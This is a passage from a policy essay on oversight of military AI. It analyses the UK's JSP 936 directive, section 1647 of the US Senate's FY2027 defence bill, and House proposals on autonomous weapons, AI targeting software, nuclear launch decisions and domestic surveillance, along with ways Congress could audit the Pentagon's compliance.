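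Contracts often treat monitoring after delivery as an optional extra, so it depends on goodwill and spare money. Cooke wants a protected budget for it and a named person who must decide whether to retrain a model when agreed warning signs appear. Otherwise, operators could report the same mistake for months while each office waits for another to act.

It is hard to know how much of JSP 936 the ministry follows in practice. Goussac and Boulanin looked at Britain, the United States and Ukraine, and concluded that it is hard to establish how states apply their commitments on responsible AI when they speed up procurement. Britain's 2024 general procurement model aims to deliver digital projects within three years and brings in experts at the start, but does not explicitly mention those commitments. In Ukraine, products on the state's online market for military technology reportedly go through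 a legal and ethical review, but few details are public.

The Ministry of Defence has published a summary of its Responsible AI Senior Officers' work. The directive JSP 936 also requires each main organisation to produce an annual statement on AI ethics, with evidence that auditors can check. These statements go to the second permanent under secretary, but the directive does not require the ministry to publish them. Parliament could ask for a few yearly figures that would reveal little to an enemy: how many projects received each risk rating, how often teams adapted a requirement they could not meet, and how many systems the ministry halted.

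## Congress and the 2027 defence bill

Britain's Ministry of Defence can rewrite JSP 936 at any time, and the Pentagon can do the same with its directive on autonomous weapons. A contract is almost as easy to change if both parties agree. OpenAI, for example, announced new surveillance wording for its classified deal three days after signing it. Only Congress can change a statute, and it needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto.

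A statute would also prevent Hegseth's "Barrier Removal Board" from waiving the weapons directive's requirements, even if Congress copied the directive into law word for word and engineers noticed no change.

### How Congress makes the annual defence bill

Every year Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets policy for the Pentagon and authorises its spending. Both parties treat it as a bill that must pass, so members try to attach their other projects to it. According to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026), most successful federal lawmaking on AI since the release of ChatGPT has come through this bill.

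Each chamber's armed services committee writes its own version of the defence bill. Normally each chamber then debates and passes a bill, and negotiators merge the two. The 2027 bill met more resistance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The Senate committee approved its version by 18 votes to 9 on 10 June, after meeting almost entirely in closed session. On 14 July the full Senate voted 50–46 to move towards debating it, short of the 60 votes required. The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, with an unrelated bill on voter eligibility attached.

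The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December and described it as the product of its own bill and the House's. This suggests that the full Senate never passed its own version, so senators outside the committee had little chance to amend the AI provisions.

The negotiated text is the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. It had no bill number when it was released, so neither chamber had passed it at that point. One section covers deputy directors for the Pentagon's independent testing office and the availability of the office's annual reports. It is unclear whether the Senate committee's main section on AI and autonomous weapons survived the negotiations, or whether Congress has since passed the bill. The June text may therefore not have become law.

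### What the Senate committee approved

Several Democrats introduced bills on military AI shortly before the committee met. The committee's text largely follows a bill from Chris Coons and Jack Reed and includes large parts of another from Mark Kelly and Suhas Subramanyam, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee's Republican majority accepted this text. Elissa Slotkin, Adam Schiff and Kirsten Gillibrand had also introduced bills.

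Section 1647 of the U.S. Senate's *S. 4784* (2026) would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities" as far as practicable, with appropriate human oversight. Much of the rest comes from the directive.

| Requirement | Already in the directive? | What the Senate text would change |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate human judgment over force | Yes | Makes it law and adds two levels of risk |
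| Ways to supervise an attack, step in and stop it | Partly: operators must be able to switch functions off | Lets people step in "at all stages" of a mission, where the design allows |
| Manual control when an enemy jams or deceives the system | No, but a weapon that cannot attack as intended must break off or ask for input | New, where the design allows |
| Records of target data, the system's logic and operators' actions | No specific rule | New |
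| Senior review | Yes, with exemptions | Adds some targeting software, but gives fewer officials a say |
| Realistic testing | Yes | Makes the independent testing office responsible |
| Central repository of incidents | No | New |
| Ban on AI deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | No | New |

The committee did not settle what "appropriate levels of human judgment" means. Its text sets two "levels", but they describe the danger to people if a weapon fails, which is little or none for Level 1 and moderate to high for Level 2. An officer would learn from the text that a Level 2 weapon needs the full set of tests, but not whether approving forty targets in six minutes involves enough human judgment.

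The design requirements apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and those on supervision, intervention and manual control only "when appropriate given system design". A company could build a drone that ignores all radio signals after launch, to prevent jamming, and then argue that a stop button is not appropriate for that design. Both qualifications were already in Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, so the Republican majority did not add them. Some qualification is unavoidable, since nobody can take manual control of a distant drone when the enemy has jammed its radio link.

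The incident repository is probably the most useful new provision. Units would have to report near misses as well as accidents, including cases where a system chose a wrong target but nobody fired. The Pentagon would model the repository on aviation reporting systems. At present, if a reviewer rejects a proposed target because it is now a clinic, another headquarters using the same records might never learn of the error.

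### Who reviews a weapon, and how often

The Senate text is weaker than the directive in one respect. The directive requires approval for an autonomous weapon from three senior officials before development and from three before use. Under section 1647, the under secretary for research and engineering would do both reviews, in consultation with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The defense secretary could also assign the reviews to someone else, and the section does not require that person to be independent of the unit that wants the weapon.

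Kelly's bill had a stricter check, which would have barred the Pentagon from fielding any weapon that can attack without human supervision until the director of the testing office certified it. A separate team would first have tried to jam and deceive the weapon, and testers would have had to repeat their work after any significant software update. The committee kept a large role for the testing office but dropped the director's power to block a weapon by withholding certification. The office may struggle even with this smaller role, because Hegseth has already cut its staff and the Pentagon has proposed cutting its budget by two-thirds.

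The committee added a three-year limit to each approval. That is reasonable for a missile but very long for an AI model, since a supplier replacing its model as quickly as Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 could do so about 15 times before the approval expired. The approval would also cover a "substantially similar variant". Testers would still have to check that an update had not damaged critical safety features, but the section does not specify how different a new model must be before it needs a full review.

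### Software that proposes targets

Section 1647 would go furthest beyond the directive by covering software used in lethal targeting. It would apply to AI used to confirm that a target is valid, support the decision to attack, track a chosen target, or calculate how to hit it. This probably includes much of what the Maven system does. If the section had been law before the Minab strike, the Pentagon would have had to keep records that could show what the software displayed and what its operators did.

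Finding possible targets is not clearly on the list. If officers used the convoy tool only to suggest artillery targets, and confirmed them with something else, the Pentagon could argue that the section did not apply. Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (*HALO Act*) would have closed this gap, because it covers weapon systems that use AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets". It would also have required accountable individuals for each system.

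The section's drafting could also cause trouble. It exempts "systems that are not weapon systems", which fairly describes Maven, but another subsection expressly includes targeting software. A court would probably follow the express inclusion, because the exception would otherwise cancel it. However, the Pentagon's lawyers would interpret the text long before a court did, and they could rely on the exception.

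The section's most serious weakness may be in wartime. Under its closing rule, nothing in the section prevents the "rapid development and deployment" of AI in a crisis, conflict or war. This could mean that commanders may move quickly as long as they follow the rules. The Pentagon could also read it as permission to skip any requirement that slows deployment, and could have made that argument throughout the war with Iran.

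### Nuclear launch and nuclear targeting

The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on nuclear launch decisions does not bind a later president. Section 1647 of the bill would bar the defence secretary from using AI "for the decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", unless another statute allowed it. Members of both parties had sought a ban like this since 2023.

The prohibition covers the final decision and little of what leads up to it. An AI system could report incoming missiles, estimate that they will land in 12 minutes, and recommend one of three responses. If the president chose that response with no time to check the warning or ask for a fourth option, the decision would still comply with the prohibition because a person made it.

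Gillibrand's bill of 2 June would have gone further and banned AI in nuclear targeting, the Arms Control Association reports. The committee left out the targeting ban. Such a ban would be harder to write because image-recognition software that finds mobile missile launchers also serves conventional forces and arms control inspectors. But Congress could have banned AI from choosing nuclear targets or recommending a launch without banning image-recognition software.

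### Surveillance of Americans

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) links the Senate text to the two uses of Claude that Anthropic refused to allow. It reports that the bill would ban the use of AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States, but the bill's wording is much weaker.

Section 1647 would restrict AI surveillance "regardless of the origin of the data used", which seems to include bought data such as phone-location records on people near military bases. But it covers only surveillance that the Constitution does not otherwise permit, and it exempts activities that follow "applicable provisions of law". Since the law on buying such records is unsettled, the office that buys them could probably go ahead.

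The surveillance ban in section 1647 may not apply to the office's software. The section covers only lethal autonomous weapons and AI used in lethal targeting, and other systems are "not subject to the requirements of this section". A program that profiles people living near a base falls into neither category. A judge might object that this reading leaves the ban with almost no effect, when Congress presumably meant it to have one. Putting the ban in a separate section would have been safer.

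The Arms Control Association found the committee's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in other Democratic senators' proposals, and attributed the difference to the Coons–Reed bill. Kelly's bill must be an exception, since it does not deal with surveillance. A stronger provision would forbid the Pentagon from using AI to search purchased records about Americans without court approval.

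### The House's lighter approach

The House committee mostly told the Pentagon to write the rules itself. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the committee's version would give the department a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and ends each use of force. Trump's June memorandum had given the Pentagon only 90 days.

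The House text covered more software than the Senate's. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, it called for guidelines on AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, including target development. But the Pentagon would write those guidelines and could later loosen them. The negotiators therefore had to choose between the House's broader coverage, which came with few fixed rules, and the Senate's narrower coverage, which came with many.

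A separate House bill from July, the *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act*, was stricter in places. It would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any decision to use such a system to kill. Because any one of these would be enough, a commander could comply by overseeing an attack without approving each target.

### For and against a statute

In October, with negotiations still under way, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to put robust limits in the bill, so that the Pentagon would protect safety, act ethically and meet its legal obligations as it developed AI. The center is a left-leaning think tank, but the demand has had support elsewhere. A June letter organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation cited Vice President J.D. Vance's call to keep life-and-death decisions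 in human hands. Its signers included a former general counsel of the Army and a former Pentagon director of AI policy.

The best argument for a statute is that it applies to every supplier and outlasts the people who negotiated it. Anthropic's limits stopped applying to the Pentagon's systems once Claude was gone from them, and OpenAI's limits do not bind Google. A statute would also help soldiers, because an officer who refuses to approve targets without checking them could cite it.

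Those who prefer a directive worry about rigidity, since Congress could easily write a rule around today's drones and language models and then take years to correct it. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, describes the Senate's approach to defence innovation as at times more rigid than the House's. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that the rules expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to review them. The Senate text describes itself as temporary "until the governed technologies mature", but it has no end date and does not specify who decides when they have matured.

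Section 1647 could also slow development, because it would require a review before prototyping as well as before use, and would extend reviews to targeting software. A drone unit that often changes its software would have to determine each time whether the new version was "substantially similar" to the last. Congress could reduce the delay by requiring records, incident reports and a human launch decision in law, while leaving test methods to the directive. Those three requirements should not go out of date quickly, and none needs a long review.

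The objection about presidential power is harder to settle. The Constitution makes the president commander in chief but gives Congress the power to fund the armed forces and make rules for them. A law requiring a way to stop every armed drone looks like an ordinary rule about equipment, while a law dictating which targets a commander may approve on a particular night would look much more like command. Most of section 1647 is the first kind of law. Still, presidents of both parties have signed defence acts while objecting that certain sections intrude on their authority, and a president could do the same here.

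Under Kelly's provision, the Pentagon could still revise its policy but could not weaken it below the statute's requirements, though the statute's qualifications would leave it plenty of discretion. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) slightly overstates this effect when it says the provision would effectively override Trump's order to revise the directive. Kelly still voted against the committee's bill, citing its $1.15 trillion cost and the administration's lack of transparency.

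### How Congress would notice a breach

Congress has already passed three laws to find out how the Pentagon uses its weapons directive. DefenseScoop's *Congress wants alerts on any DOD autonomous weapons policy revamps* (2023) describes the first, which requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the policy. If officials have finished the overdue update without announcing it, the committees should still know.

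Under the second law, the Pentagon must send Congress a yearly list of the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved, refused or exempted from review by a waiver, and of those still under review. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that each list must be unclassified but may have a classified annex, and that the requirement ends on 31 December 2029. The third law, from 2025, requires written notice within 30 days of each waiver, with the reason and the expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues argue that Congress should also ask for notice when the Pentagon extends a waiver, since a six-month waiver could otherwise run for years.

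All three laws rely on the Pentagon to report on itself. If officials classify a drone as semi-autonomous, it needs no senior review and will not appear on the yearly list. The secret annex may contain the most important cases, and members who read it cannot discuss them in public or ask an outside engineer whether the explanation makes sense.

Section 1647 would add an annual report until 2037 but does not specify what it must contain. Kelly's bill would have required reports twice a year, including a summary of the weapons in development or use. It would also have required regular classified briefings on problems found through the incident repository. The committee kept the repository but dropped the briefings. Operators could report concerns "without fear of reprisal", but the section gives them no way to take those concerns to Congress.

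Section 1634 of the committee's bill would give Congress more information. It resembles the supplier-reporting rules that Banks and Gillibrand proposed in October. If a large AI contractor told the Pentagon about an acute security risk, such as stolen model weights, the defense secretary would have seven days to notify both armed services committees. This would help with faults at the supplier, but not with a headquarters misusing a model that worked properly.

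Someone outside the chain of command has to look at the records to find that kind of breach. The Government Accountability Office could do this with cleared staff, if Congress gave it access to the complete log of attacks and let it choose the cases. If the operator had no real chance to check the target in 5% of attacks, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of these about 95% of the time. The auditors could then tell the committees in secret what happened and publish only the number of failures. The audit would be worthless if the Pentagon chose the 60 cases or left some attacks out of the log.

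Congress would also need a way to respond. Courts are unlikely to help, because the people with the strongest complaint may be foreigners who never learn which software selected them. Lawmakers can hold up nominations, call hearings and withhold money. The committee's bill already withholds money over a late missile strategy, limiting the Air Force secretary's office to 85% of its travel budget until Congress receives the strategy. Section 1647 has no comparable penalty.
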